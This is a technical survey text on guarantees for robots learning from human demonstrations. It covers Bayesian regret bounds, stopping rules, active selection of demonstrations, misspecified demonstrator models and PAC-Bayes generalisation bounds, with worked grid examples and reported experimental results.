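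If the true penalty for mud is 2, the demonstrator takes the detour on the first choice 21% of the time, which leads the robot to stop with the wrong plan. Otherwise, the robot keeps watching, and later choices may still mislead it, so it ends up with the wrong plan about 40% of the time in total. Across many demonstrators in the proportions the prior assumes, only about 4% of the robots that settle on the detour are wrong, which is within the guaranteed 5%. But if everyone who uses the robot minds mud only a little, about 40% of the robots will be wrong.

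de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, found the same pattern in simulated experiments. Their simulated researcher compared two hypotheses about the average height of a crop, using a standard prior for the size of the difference. When they drew the true difference from that prior, the calculated odds matched the actual frequencies, even if the researcher stopped as soon as the odds reached ten to one. When they fixed the difference at a plausible value instead, the odds were slightly wrong for a fixed sample size and much too high when the researcher stopped early. They conclude that repeated checking is safe for someone whose prior expresses real beliefs, but can be a problem for someone who chose it for convenience. Brown and Niekum and Trinh and colleagues all used uniform priors, and Brown and Niekum left the effect of other priors to future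 work.

The proof also assumes that the demonstrator doesn't change. Gelman (2014) points out that an analyst can ignore a data-dependent stopping rule only if the model allows for change over time. These methods model the demonstrator with a constant β, so they don't allow for a person who starts clumsily and improves, or who gets tired after the 30th demonstration.

The proof also does not cover selective reporting. If an engineer discards each set of demonstrations that gives a high bound and starts again with the same person, the set that finally passes can't be treated as if it had been collected without selection. Giordano shows that this selection changes the posterior, because the chance of obtaining a passing set depends on the unknown quantity. To avoid the problem, the robot should keep all the demonstrations, including those from sets that did not pass.

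Even with a perfect prior and demonstrator, repeated checking makes the Bayesian procedure's margin for MCMC sampling error less reliable. That margin is a frequentist bound with 95% confidence, and the robot draws a new sample at each check. Suppose the true value-at-risk stays just above the tolerance for 20 checks. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one bound falls below the tolerance can be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Dividing the 5% among the 20 checks keeps this chance at or below 5%. With 495 samples and α = 0.95, the robot would then use the 484th smallest regret instead of the 478th. Drawing more samples would reduce the extra margin, which takes more computing time but no more demonstrations.

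## Choosing which demonstrations to collect

A robot can stop sooner if its demonstrations settle what it is unsure about. On the small grid, two demonstrations brought the 95% bound on regret down to zero. Both were at the start, where the demonstrator has to choose between the mud and the detour. The table repeats the calculation for a demonstrator who shows the best action in one cell over and over, with the same ten equally likely penalties for mud and β = 1.

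| Cell | Action shown | Demonstrations until the bound is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Top left (start) | Down | 2 |
| Bottom middle | Right | 6 |
| Bottom left | Right | 12 |
| Bottom right | Up | Never |

In the bottom right cell, moving up to the goal is best whatever the mud penalty is, and the model gives that move the same probability for every penalty, so no number of demonstrations there would change the posterior. In the bottom middle cell, the demonstrator takes the grass route instead of the mud route, but the mud route is no shorter, so this choice is only weak evidence that the mud penalty is high.

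### Asking where the risk is highest

People often can't tell which demonstrations a robot needs, so Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the robot ask for them. After each demonstration, the robot calculates the value-at-risk of its regret separately for each possible starting state. It asks for the correct action in the state with the highest value-at-risk, and stops when that value-at-risk is below the tolerance. This is stricter than a bound on average regret, which can be low even when regret from one starting state is high.

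On the small grid, a robot that plans to take the detour has a value-at-risk of 1.54 at the start. The value-at-risk is zero in every other cell because the robot's planned moves there are best for all ten penalties. The robot would ask about the start twice and then stop.

Choosing which demonstrations to collect reduces the number needed most when informative states are rare. On a grid where few cells revealed anything about the reward, Brown and colleagues found that random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. They also tested a version in which the robot shows a route and a person marks the good and bad parts. On grids with 48 features, where almost any route was informative, choosing the riskiest starting point was only slightly better than choosing at random.

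Trinh and colleagues used the same rule in their two finite tasks. The robot needed demonstrations in 12.95% fewer states to meet its tolerance for normalised regret, and in 13.24% fewer to show the required improvement over a baseline, with no loss of accuracy.

The riskiest state is not always the best one to ask the expert about, because the loss may come from a later decision. Bajgar and colleagues give an example in which a robot gains or loses 2 on one decision, then gains or loses 10 on the next, without knowing which action is better in either. If it is equally likely to start at either decision and the discount factor γ is 0.9, its expected regret is 10.5. The risk is highest at the first decision, since a robot that starts there can get both wrong. But seeing the expert make the first decision lowers the expected regret only to 9.5, while seeing the second lowers it to 1.

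The paper's own method selects demonstrations where the expert's action should reveal most about whether the robot's planned action is right, nearly right or wrong. On ten-by-ten grids with two possible starting cells, a version that gives more weight to the cells the robot is expected to visit did much better than the value-at-risk rule. On eight-by-eight grids where the robot could start anywhere, the two rules did about equally well.

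A badly designed rule for choosing demonstrations can be worse than no rule. Sehee Kweon and colleagues proposed that the robot request demonstrations where the expert's next action is hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested this on a grid with a "jail" cell that nobody can leave. All actions in that cell are equally good, so the expert's choice is always unpredictable, and the robot kept requesting demonstrations there and learned nothing useful. With Bajgar and colleagues' own methods, the robot found the best policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

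### The smallest teaching set

A teacher who already knows the reward can choose demonstrations better than a robot that has to guess what to ask. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) look for the fewest demonstrations such a teacher needs to convey a task. They assume the teacher makes no mistakes, so each demonstrated action must be at least as good as every alternative, which constrains the reward. Many of these constraints follow from others, so the teacher needs only the smallest set of demonstrations whose constraints imply all the rest. Finding that set is a *set-cover problem*.

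Suppose a robot works in two rooms laid out like the small grid, one with mud in the top middle cell and the other with gravel there. The robot doesn't know the penalty for crossing grass, mud or gravel, and the best route in both rooms is the detour. After removing redundant conditions on these penalties, only three remain.

| Demonstrated cell | Grass costs at least 0 | Mud costs at least 2.71 times as much as grass | Gravel costs at least 2.71 times as much as grass |
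|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the mud room | Yes | Yes | No |
| Start of the gravel room | Yes | No | Yes |
| Any of the other eight cells | Yes | No | No |

The smallest teaching set has two demonstrations, one from each start cell. Demonstrations from all eight other cells would still be consistent with mud and gravel having the same penalty as grass, and with equal penalties the robot should drive straight across.

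The smallest set of demonstrations is hard to compute when there are many conditions, so Brown and Niekum's program repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most remaining conditions. On 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features, it chose 17.2 state-action pairs on average and took about a second. A robot that learned from these pairs chose a wrong action in 0.7% of cells. An older method by Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes is designed to shrink the volume of possible rewards. Its most precise version took nearly three hours and stopped at an average of 8.5 pairs, which left 18.6% of the robot's actions wrong.

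A robot can't calculate its own teaching set, because that requires knowing the best policy, but researchers can use the set to judge how well a robot chooses its questions. On 100 random ten-by-ten grids, questions chosen by value-at-risk did almost as well as the teaching set, while asking where the expert's action was most uncertain ended up no better than asking at random.

A teaching set can be tiny if the robot assumes a simple rule. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023) describes a game with six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. The player must pick the diamond with the most edges, or the one furthest to the right if there is a tie. Without such an assumption, a robot would have to see all 15,624 possible boards, but two are enough for a robot that scores each slot by a weighted sum of its position and its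 number of edges. A board of identical diamonds can show that further right is better. A board where the correct choice is on the far left, with just one more edge than a diamond on the far right, can show that an extra edge outweighs any difference in position.

### Collecting demonstrations one at a time with a guarantee

In *Screw Geometry Meets Bandits*, Das, Patankar and colleagues (2024) applied active collection to a real robot arm learning to pour into a bowl and scoop from it. A person guides the arm through the task by hand. The software divides the recorded motion into *screw* segments, each a rotation about an axis combined with a slide along it, and adapts them to new bowl positions. This preserves requirements such as keeping a cup upright until it is over the bowl. The adapted plan can still fail, typically because a joint would have to bend too far.

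To find out where plans fail, the team divided a work area of 0.37 by 1.02 metres into K = 16 regions. In each region, the computer tries N random task positions in simulation and records how often none of the demonstrations yields a workable plan, where

N = (2/ε²) · ln(2K/δ)

Finding the region with the most failures is a *bandit* problem, like that of a gambler who tries several slot machines to learn which pays out most often. The robot asks for its next demonstration at one of the failed positions in the worst region. It stops when the estimated failure rate there is at most 1 − β − ε. Here β is the required success rate, not the demonstrator's rationality, and ε is the allowance for error in the estimate.

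With β = 0.95, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, N is 32,308, so each round takes about 517,000 simulated attempts. The worst region may fail at most 3% of the time. The robot needed two demonstrations for pouring and four for scooping. In 1,000 simulated repetitions for each of several values of K, it never needed more than seven for pouring or five for scooping.

Dividing the area into regions matters because the average success rate can be high even when planning often fails in one part of the area. When the team treated the whole area as one region, two demonstrations met the 95% requirement, but when it checked 16 regions, it found a corner where planning succeeded only 60% of the time.

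The guarantee covers whether a plan exists within the joint limits, not whether the liquid ends up in the bowl. The team ran plans on the robot for 32 random positions where planning had succeeded in simulation, and no joint exceeded its limit. The method also needs many more simulated attempts when there are more objects. If a second bowl could stand in any of the 16 regions, there would be 256 combinations and about 11.8 million attempts per round.

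In theory, choosing which questions to ask the expert can save far more data than it has in these experiments. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) compares ways of identifying one rule among M candidates in a constructed problem. There, 2M · ln(2/δ) random successful demonstrations are enough to identify the rule with confidence 1 − δ, which is 7,555 demonstrations for 1,024 candidates at 95% confidence. A learner that can ask the expert to judge its own proposals would need only ten yes-or-no verdicts if each one halved the list of candidates.

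Most practical methods have no comparable guarantee. In the best-known one, DAgger, the robot runs its own policy and an expert labels the states it reaches. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that DAgger's error bounds rest on assumptions about the learning algorithm and do not guarantee performance from a finite amount of data. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets a threshold for how unfamiliar a state must be before the robot asks about it. The threshold avoids near-duplicate labels but does not bound regret. In *Robot Policy Transfer with Online Demonstrations* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025), the robot requests demonstrations from the starting points of its most uncertain recent attempts until a fixed budget runs out.

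*DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) lets a simulated robot practise, groups its failures by where and when they begin, and requests a demonstration aimed at one of the largest groups. After 20 requested demonstrations, it had the highest average success rate in all ten settings, including one tie. Its average lead over the next best method was 2.8 percentage points. On the three tasks where the number of demonstrations was varied, the lead was largest with the fewest demonstrations.

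### What selection does to a bound

Selected demonstrations are no longer i.i.d., which undermines the bounds based on Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose a robot on the small grid starts in the top left cell in 10% of its tasks and in the bottom right cell in the other 90%. The demonstrator's average feature count for grass is then 0.1 × 3.44 + 0.9 × 1, or about 1.24. A robot that requests demonstrations only from the top left, where it has the most to learn, will measure 3.44. As it collects more demonstrations, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality will shrink around 3.44 instead of the correct average of 1.24.

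The robot can correct this by averaging the demonstrations from each starting cell separately, then weighting each average by how often the robot starts in that cell. It needs at least one demonstration from every starting cell, including those where it has nothing to learn, and it has to know how often each cell occurs as a start.

Das and colleagues avoid the problem because their confidence level depends on the simulated positions rather than the demonstrations. The computer draws these positions at random after each new demonstration, so it doesn't matter how the robot or the teacher chose the demonstrations. However, the 95% confidence level applies to each round separately. Keeping 95% confidence across all seven rounds together would take about 42,000 simulated attempts per region instead of 32,308, but it would not require more demonstrations.

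The Bayesian bounds also allow the robot to choose the states. Their likelihood uses the probability of the demonstrator's action given the state, so it doesn't depend on how the state was chosen. If the robot picks states using only the demonstrations it has already seen, the probability of each pick is the same under every reward function and cancels out of the posterior, as the stopping rule did in the previous section.

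The argument fails if a teacher chooses actions to instruct. Suppose the true penalty for mud is 5, and the robot considers penalties of 2 and 5 equally likely, with β = 1. The teacher drives from the start into the mud to show the robot how to get out. The robot interprets this as a preference, and its probability that the penalty is 2 rises to 87%. A second such lesson raises it to 98%. The robot then plans to drive through the mud and calculates a 95% bound of zero on its regret, although its true regret is 2.06.

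A teacher's choice of states can carry information too. The standard likelihood doesn't account for the extra information in a teacher's choice of the most revealing examples, so the robot may ask for demonstrations it doesn't need. Brown and Niekum therefore multiply each reward function's likelihood by exp(−λ × gap), where the gap is how much less informative the demonstrations are than the best teaching set of the same size for that reward function. A larger λ means more confidence that the teacher is choosing examples carefully, and λ = 0 gives the standard method.

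In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, this change helped the robot learn from fewer demonstrations when they came from a teaching set. It also narrows the posterior, which tightens the bound. That extra confidence is unjustified if the person is doing the task without trying to teach. Brown and Niekum leave estimating how informative a teacher is to future work.

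## When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

The teacher who drove into the mud misled the robot because the softmax model treats every action as an attempt to do the task well. Bayesian bounds also rest on several other assumptions. The table shows how much it helps to collect more demonstrations when an assumption is wrong.

| Assumption | Do more demonstrations repair an error? |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator follows the softmax formula | Not reliably, and they can make it worse |
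| The value of β is right | Often, but the bound may be false in the meantime |
| The features cover everything the demonstrator cares about | No |
| The prior gives the true reward a reasonable probability | Yes, if that probability isn't zero and the demonstrations bear on it |
| The robot knows how actions change the world and how the demonstrator discounts later rewards | No |
| The sampler has converged | No, the computer has to run it for longer |

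The most dangerous errors are in the likelihood, because they can make a bound narrower and false at the same time.

### What one slip does

Suppose the reward function is either A or B, and the demonstrator can go left or right. Left is better by 0.1 under A, and right is better by 0.1 under B. The robot starts out treating A and B as equally likely. Each time the demonstrator goes right, the softmax formula multiplies the odds in favour of B by e^(β × 0.1), which is 148 at β = 50 and 1.6 at β = 5.

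Now suppose A is true, and the demonstrator's first action is a slip to the right. With β = 50, the robot assigns B a probability of 99.3%, plans to go right and calculates a 95% bound of zero on its regret. Its true regret is 0.1. With β = 5, it also plans to go right, but it assigns B a probability of only 62%, so the bound is 0.1, which is correct.

A demonstrator who slips 10% of the time mostly goes left, so further demonstrations would expose the slip. But a robot that stops as soon as its bound is low enough may never see those demonstrations. In the table, the robot watches this demonstrator until it is 95% sure which action is better.

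| Assumed β | Lead that one action needs over the other | Average demonstrations | Chance of stopping with the wrong plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 7.5 | 0.0002% |
| 22 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 10% |

A β of 22 matches the demonstrator's true slip rate. If the robot assumes a β of 5 instead, it needs three times as many demonstrations. If it assumes 50, it needs one or two fewer than at 22, but it is wrong 10% of the time although it calculates a 0.7% chance of error.

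### Experiments with noisy demonstrations

Brown and Niekum tested their bounds with demonstrators that acted at random a fifth of the time. Some of the random actions happened to be the best ones, so at most about 15% of the actions were mistakes. A β of 50 often made the bounds too low, but with β between 1 and 10 they were highly accurate and still tighter than the worst-case feature-count bound.

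Earlier studies with expert demonstrations had used β values from 25 to 500, so a β of 50 was not unusual. These values depend on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probability of every action unchanged. A value that worked in one paper may therefore be far too high in another.

Trinh and colleagues ran a small experiment on their stopping rule, varying the percentage of suboptimal demonstrations. The robot's accuracy at judging whether it had enough demonstrations stayed above 95% until about 30% of them were suboptimal. The rate at which it wrongly declared that it had enough rose faster than accuracy fell, but stayed below 5% until about 20% were suboptimal. The people in their user study made few enough mistakes to stay within both limits.

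The number of demonstrations the robot requested showed no clear trend as the noise increased, so the robot did not compensate for poorer demonstrations by collecting more. A person who always makes the same mistake in the same place may be harder to learn from than these percentages suggest, because a repeated mistake looks like a preference.

### Errors that more demonstrations don't repair

The softmax formula makes a serious mistake exponentially less likely than a minor one, but an inattentive person may make both equally often. Suppose a robot is learning whether to lift glasses with a careful grip or a quick one. The careful grip is better by 10 under the true reward, because the quick one sometimes breaks a glass. The robot also considers a reward under which the quick grip is better by 0.5, and it assumes β = 5.

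Each careful lift multiplies the odds in favour of the true reward by 13, but a single quick lift divides them by about 5 × 10²¹. If the person forgets to be careful once in ten lifts, the odds after ten demonstrations are about 400 billion to one in favour of the false reward. The robot then plans to use the quick grip. Its bound on regret is zero, but its true regret is 10. More demonstrations with the same share of slips make it more confident in the false reward.

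In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out which errors in their assumptions the standard demonstrator models tolerate when data is unlimited. A model that assumes a perfect demonstrator tolerates none. The softmax model still leads to the best policy if, in every state, the demonstrator chooses the best action more often than any other.

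The person lifting glasses meets that condition, but the robot still fails. The theorem allows the reward function to take any form, so some reward always reproduces the observed behaviour. A reward that made the careful grip better by 0.44 would predict careful lifts 90% of the time, but it wasn't one of the two rewards the robot considered. A robot that describes rewards with eight terrain weights can have the same problem.

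Skalse and Abate also prove that the softmax model is robust to a wrong β. With unlimited data, a robot that assumes twice the true β infers rewards half as large, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A bound on raw regret would also be halved, but normalised regret would stay the same. Brown and Niekum fix the size of the reward function, however, so their robot can't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards, and the relative weights it infers for the terrains may shift instead.

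The theorems are much less favourable when the robot has the wrong discount factor or the wrong model of how actions change the world. For some rewards, even a tiny error in either can put the inferred reward about half the maximum possible distance from the true one. For example, on the small grid, a short-sighted demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.5 prefers the detour whenever the penalty for mud is more than 1.75. A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers from the detour that the penalty is more than 2.71. If the true penalty is 2, the robot takes the detour, and its regret is 0.64 when calculated with a discount factor of 0.9. More demonstrations of the detour reinforce the robot's mistaken inference.

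Missing features cause similar errors. Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot has the same features as the demonstrator and can translate the demonstrator's states and actions into its own. Suppose the top middle cell of the small grid contains a loose cable instead of mud, and the robot's features record only grass. The demonstrator always goes round the cable. The robot infers that grass carries a penalty, since the demonstrator leaves it for the goal, and then takes the shortest route, which crosses the cable. Its bound on regret is zero. If the cable is as bad as mud, the robot's true regret is 2.06, and a thousand more demonstrations of the detour would not change its plan.

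Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that omits relevant features can lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour. A robot can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. If a person takes the long way round because their controller can't make a tight turn, the robot may conclude that they dislike the short way. Rachel Freedman and colleagues found that such errors are sometimes catastrophic.

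More data corrects a wrong assumption about the demonstrator's starting beliefs better than it corrects a wrong assumption about how the demonstrator makes choices. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) simulated an observer trying to infer what a demonstrator had learned while the demonstrator was still learning which of four options gave the highest reward. A wrong assumption about the demonstrator's initial uncertainty caused the largest errors early on, but these generally shrank over 2,000 steps. A wrong formula for how the demonstrator turned estimates into choices left an error even when the observer knew the exact probability of every choice.

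### Estimating β

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, recommend choosing a low value for the rationality level β when no accurate estimate is available. They show that a higher β concentrates the posterior on fewer reward functions, and that after the demonstrator makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. In their simulations, overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it.

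A low β can still mislead the robot if the demonstrator is very reliable. On the small grid with β = 1, the model predicts the detour at most 49% of the time, even if the penalty for mud is 10. The robot therefore infers a very high penalty when the demonstrator takes the detour every time. If it starts by treating every whole-number penalty from 1 to 10 as equally likely, after 30 detours it assigns 96% probability to penalties above 5. If the true penalty is 5, this does no harm on the small grid. But on the first section's map with a longer detour, where the break-even penalty is about 5.2, the robot would take the detour with a regret bound of zero and a true regret of about 0.2.

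Measuring β is therefore better. Ghosal and colleagues did this with *calibration tasks*, in which people demonstrate behaviour for a reward function the robot already knows. The robot then picks the β that makes their actions most probable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that β is not identifiable without a known reward, since noisy pursuit of a large reward looks the same as careful pursuit of a small one. Trinh and colleagues suggest adding a calibration stage before the robot starts collecting demonstrations.

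In the simulations, the robot calibrated β from five demonstrations for each of four known rewards. When the demonstrator was very noisy, the robot learned much better with the calibrated value than with a default β of 1, and about as well as with the true value. Results were also better with the calibrated value in a study where seven people gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls. Calibration made little difference when the same people compared pairs of routes, which they did almost perfectly. Ghosal and colleagues also found that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations when the person is unreliable, so a robot with such a teacher may learn more by asking for comparisons.

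Calibration requires extra demonstrations, and justifying a high β requires many. In the left-or-right example, if a person makes 20 calibration choices without a slip, the slip rate could be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence, which corresponds to a β of only 18. Supporting a β of 50 would take 447 choices without a slip.

A better value of β also corrects only the amount of noise, not its pattern. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases. For short-sighted people, the calibrated β helped, but the robot often did much worse than one whose model included the bias. For people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, the calibrated β was no better than the default value.

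### Changing the likelihood

The robot can put a prior on β and average over the possible values instead of picking one. In the left-or-right example, if β is equally likely to be 5 or 50, a single slip shifts the odds by a factor of about 4 instead of 148. After one action in each direction, β = 5 is about 35 times as probable as β = 50, so inconsistent behaviour quickly lowers the robot's estimate of the demonstrator's reliability.

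The survey describes another remedy, a likelihood in which people follow the softmax formula 90% of the time and choose completely at random otherwise. This limits how much any one action can change the odds. In the glass example, a quick lift would divide the odds in favour of the true reward by 18 instead of 5 × 10²¹. After nine careful lifts and one quick one, the odds would be about 8 million to one in favour of the true reward. The 10% is also an assumption, but a rough figure is much safer than assuming people are never inattentive.

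*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses a cap on each demonstrator's regret, declared by the user, instead of a formula for behaviour. The robot keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their caps. On the small grid, suppose the demonstrator always drives through the mud, although the true penalty is 5, and so has a regret of 2.06. With a cap of 2.5, the robot keeps penalties from 1 to 5. Over that range, the detour has a maximum regret of 1.54 and the muddy route 2.06, so a cautious robot takes the detour. With a cap of 1, the robot keeps only penalties from 1 to 3, drives through the mud and calculates a maximum regret of 0.26.

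The guarantee therefore depends on the cap being high enough. Kim and colleagues prove that a standard likelihood method, even with a separate β for each demonstrator, can have a fixed error on datasets where their own method's error is arbitrarily small. Their theory assumes that each demonstrator's average behaviour is known, but estimating it takes many demonstrations, as estimating feature counts does.

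A robot could learn the behaviour model and the reward together from the same actions, which would avoid the choice of a formula or a cap, but it would still need some outside information about how the person makes choices. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to find the right combination of model and reward.

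### Rewards that the demonstrations can't tell apart

Even with a perfect model and unlimited data, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. This *unidentifiability* is harmless if the robot operates in the environment where it learned. Skalse and Abate prove that a softmax demonstrator's behaviour determines the ranking of all policies in that environment. A perfect demonstrator's behaviour generally shows only which policies are best. Occasional mistakes are therefore useful if the model is right, since their frequency shows how bad they are.

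The ambiguity matters if the effects of the robot's actions change. Suppose a fast pouring motion spills half the time and pours cleanly otherwise, and the demonstrator is indifferent between it and a slow motion with an average reward of 0. A reward of 1 for a clean pour and −1 for a spill would explain this, but so would the reverse. No number of demonstrations can distinguish the two, because the fast motion has an average reward of 0 under both.

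Now suppose a better gripper makes the fast motion pour cleanly 51% of the time. The fast motion is then worth 0.02 under the first reward and −0.02 under the second, so the best action differs between them. A robot that picks the wrong action has a raw regret of 0.02 but a normalised regret of 2, twice that of a random policy. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen after any change in the effects of actions, however small, and after nearly any change in the discount factor.

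Unlike a wrong likelihood, this ambiguity need not make the bound false. If the robot gives each reward a probability of one half and recalculates its bound for the new gripper, it gets a bound of 2 on normalised regret for either motion, and correctly does not stop. But more demonstrations with the old gripper won't lower that bound. The robot needs a prior that spills are bad, or demonstrations in which the motions have different effects.

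In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study how to collect such demonstrations. They assume a noisy expert similar to the softmax demonstrator, with a known β. The robot's loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other never shrinks, because it comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but do not affect behaviour in any training environment. A wrong β adds an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

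Experiments on small random tasks compared ways of using 100 demonstrations, measuring the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. With all the demonstrations from one environment, the loss was 0.182. Rotating through ten varied environments reduced it to 0.032, and letting the robot choose the most informative environment each time reduced it to 0.029. Most of the improvement therefore came from the variety. When the ten environments differed less evenly, letting the robot choose made more difference, with a loss of 0.126 compared with 0.196 for rotation.

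In a test with 100 mazes, the robot often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in them, which showed that none of the other cells was better than the rest.

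## Guarantees for environments the robot has not seen

In Villin and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations from varied environments prepared a robot for new ones better than the same number from a single environment. An owner may also want a guarantee about kitchens or mugs the robot has never encountered. *PAC-Bayes* bounds (PAC means "probably approximately correct") provide one if the robot can practise in a random sample of environments and someone scores each attempt.

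### Practising in a sample of environments

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) uses "environment" for anything outside the robot that affects the task, such as the object it has to grasp or the obstacles in its way. It assumes that all environments, past and future, come independently from the same probability distribution. The distribution can be unknown, but the method needs N environments drawn from it, usually in simulation. Each attempt gets a score between 0 and 1, where lower is better, such as 0 for a success and 1 for a failure.

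The robot draws a policy at random for each attempt. Let P₀ be the distribution it draws from before it has seen any of the N environments, and P the distribution after tuning. Then, with confidence 1 − δ,

average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in the N environments + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

Both averages are over environments and over policies drawn from P. The square root is the *slack*, which allows for the chance that the N environments suited the tuned policies unusually well. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of ln(P/P₀) over policies drawn from P, and measures how far tuning has moved the distribution. If the robot starts with 50 equally likely policies and ends up always using the same one, KL is ln 50, or about 3.9. If tuning changes nothing, KL is zero. The remaining term, ln(2√N/δ), grows as the required confidence rises, and is about 8.8 for 1,000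 environments at 99% confidence.

The complexity penalty in a PAC-Bayes bound depends only on how far P is from P₀, whereas the earlier bound for behaviour cloning had to cover every policy a network could represent. A large network can therefore still have a useful guarantee.

Each environment counts as one observation, so the steps within an attempt can depend on each other, but the environments must be independent. Five hundred consecutive views of one corridor therefore don't count as 500 environments. Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, warn that robot data are often not independent, because where a robot goes next depends on where it is now.

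Majumdar and colleagues first applied the bound without any demonstrations. A simulated vehicle had 50 possible rules for steering around obstacles. After practice on 100 courses, the bound guaranteed a success rate of 82.2% at 99% confidence, and the measured rate on new courses was 91.3%. With 10,000 courses, the guarantee rose to 90.4% and the measured rate was 91.7%. They also tuned a drone on 1,000 simulated courses. The bound guaranteed a success rate of 88.6%, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights.

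### Demonstrations as a starting point

Majumdar and colleagues suggested learning P₀ from a human expert. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (Ren, Veer and Majumdar, 2020) did this for a robot arm that picks up mugs. The team recorded 300 demonstrated grasps in about an hour, five in each of 60 simulated environments. A neural network learned to summarise each grasp in ten numbers, and to reconstruct the grasp from those numbers and a camera image. The team then froze the network, so that any ten numbers defined a policy. Drawing the numbers from a standard bell curve gave P₀, whose policies succeeded 83.3% of the time in new environments.

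The robot then practised in 500 further simulated environments, while a program adjusted the centre and width of the bell curve for each number to make the bound on the failure rate as low as possible. Before this tuning, the robot grasped mugs all along the rim, as the demonstrator had, but afterwards it grasped them in roughly one place. The bound guaranteed a success rate of 93.0% at 99% confidence, and the robot achieved 98.4% in 500 other simulated environments.

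The team used the same method to push boxes into a target area and to steer a wheeled robot past a table and a chair. They collected 300 demonstrations for pushing and 200 for navigation. All the success rates below come from simulation.

| Task | Practice environments (N) | Success before tuning | Guaranteed success | Success after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs | 500 | 83.3% | 93.0% | 98.4% |
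| Pushing, easy | 500 | 84.2% | 86.1% | 92.9% |
| Pushing, easy | 1,000 | 84.2% | 88.8% | 93.7% |
| Pushing, easy | 2,000 | 84.2% | 90.4% | 94.5% |
| Pushing, hard | 500 | 74.9% | 75.4% | 86.3% |
| Pushing, hard | 1,000 | 74.9% | 79.1% | 86.4% |
| Pushing, hard | 2,000 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 86.4% |
| Navigation | 500 | 65.4% | 72.3% | 79.1% |
| Navigation | 1,000 | 65.4% | 74.1% | 79.9% |

In the hard pushing task, using four times as many environments raised the guarantee by 5.6 percentage points but barely changed the robot's performance, so the extra environments mostly provided evidence that the policy was good.

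The number of demonstrations, m, does not appear in the bound. Demonstrations affect the bound only through P₀, and the theorem holds for any P₀ that the team fixes before looking at the N environments. The guarantee therefore remains valid even if the demonstrator is careless or the demonstrations come from a different source of environments, though bad demonstrations weaken it by raising the average cost or the KL. The 60 environments used for demonstrations can't count towards the 500.

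Ren and colleagues did not vary the number of demonstrations, but they compared two starting distributions for navigation. One always sent the robot through the same narrow gap past the furniture, and the other used several routes. Both performed about equally well before tuning. After tuning, the single-route distribution reached 70.6% and the varied one 79.9%, because in some rooms the gap was too small or had furniture hidden behind it. For this method, demonstrating several good ways to do a task is more useful than repeating the best one.

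The guarantee covers only new environments from the same source as the practice environments. The navigation experiments used one simulated home, so the guarantee covers new arrangements of furniture there, not other homes. The mugs came from 50 computer models, which the team divided between demonstrations, practice and testing, then rescaled to make many sizes. The 500 practice environments therefore use fewer than 50 shapes. Strictly, the 93.0% applies only to new sizes and positions of those shapes. The 98.4% on other shapes is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

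### How 500 environments could certify 93%

With a KL of zero and δ = 0.01, the slack in the formula above is 0.092 for 500 environments, 0.066 for 1,000 and 0.048 for 2,000. With 500 environments, the formula can't guarantee more than 90.8% success, even for a robot that never failed in any of them.

Ren and colleagues reported a tighter version of the same theorem. If p is the average cost in the N environments, the bound is the largest q for which

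p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / N

The left side measures how surprising an average of p would be if the true average were q. The square-root formula assumes every average is as noisy as one from coin tosses, but the average varies much less when failures are rare. A robot with a true failure rate of 13% should fail in about 65 of 500 environments, so seeing only 10 failures would be strong evidence against that rate. The table compares the slack in the two versions, again with a KL of zero and 99% confidence.

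| N | Square-root formula | Tighter version, p = 0 | Tighter version, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.092 | 0.017 | 0.064 |
| 1,000 | 0.066 | 0.009 | 0.044 |
| 2,000 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.031 |

The slack falls almost as fast as 1/N if the robot never fails in practice, and eventually at about 1/√N otherwise. These are the same rates as for perfect and imperfect demonstrators, respectively.

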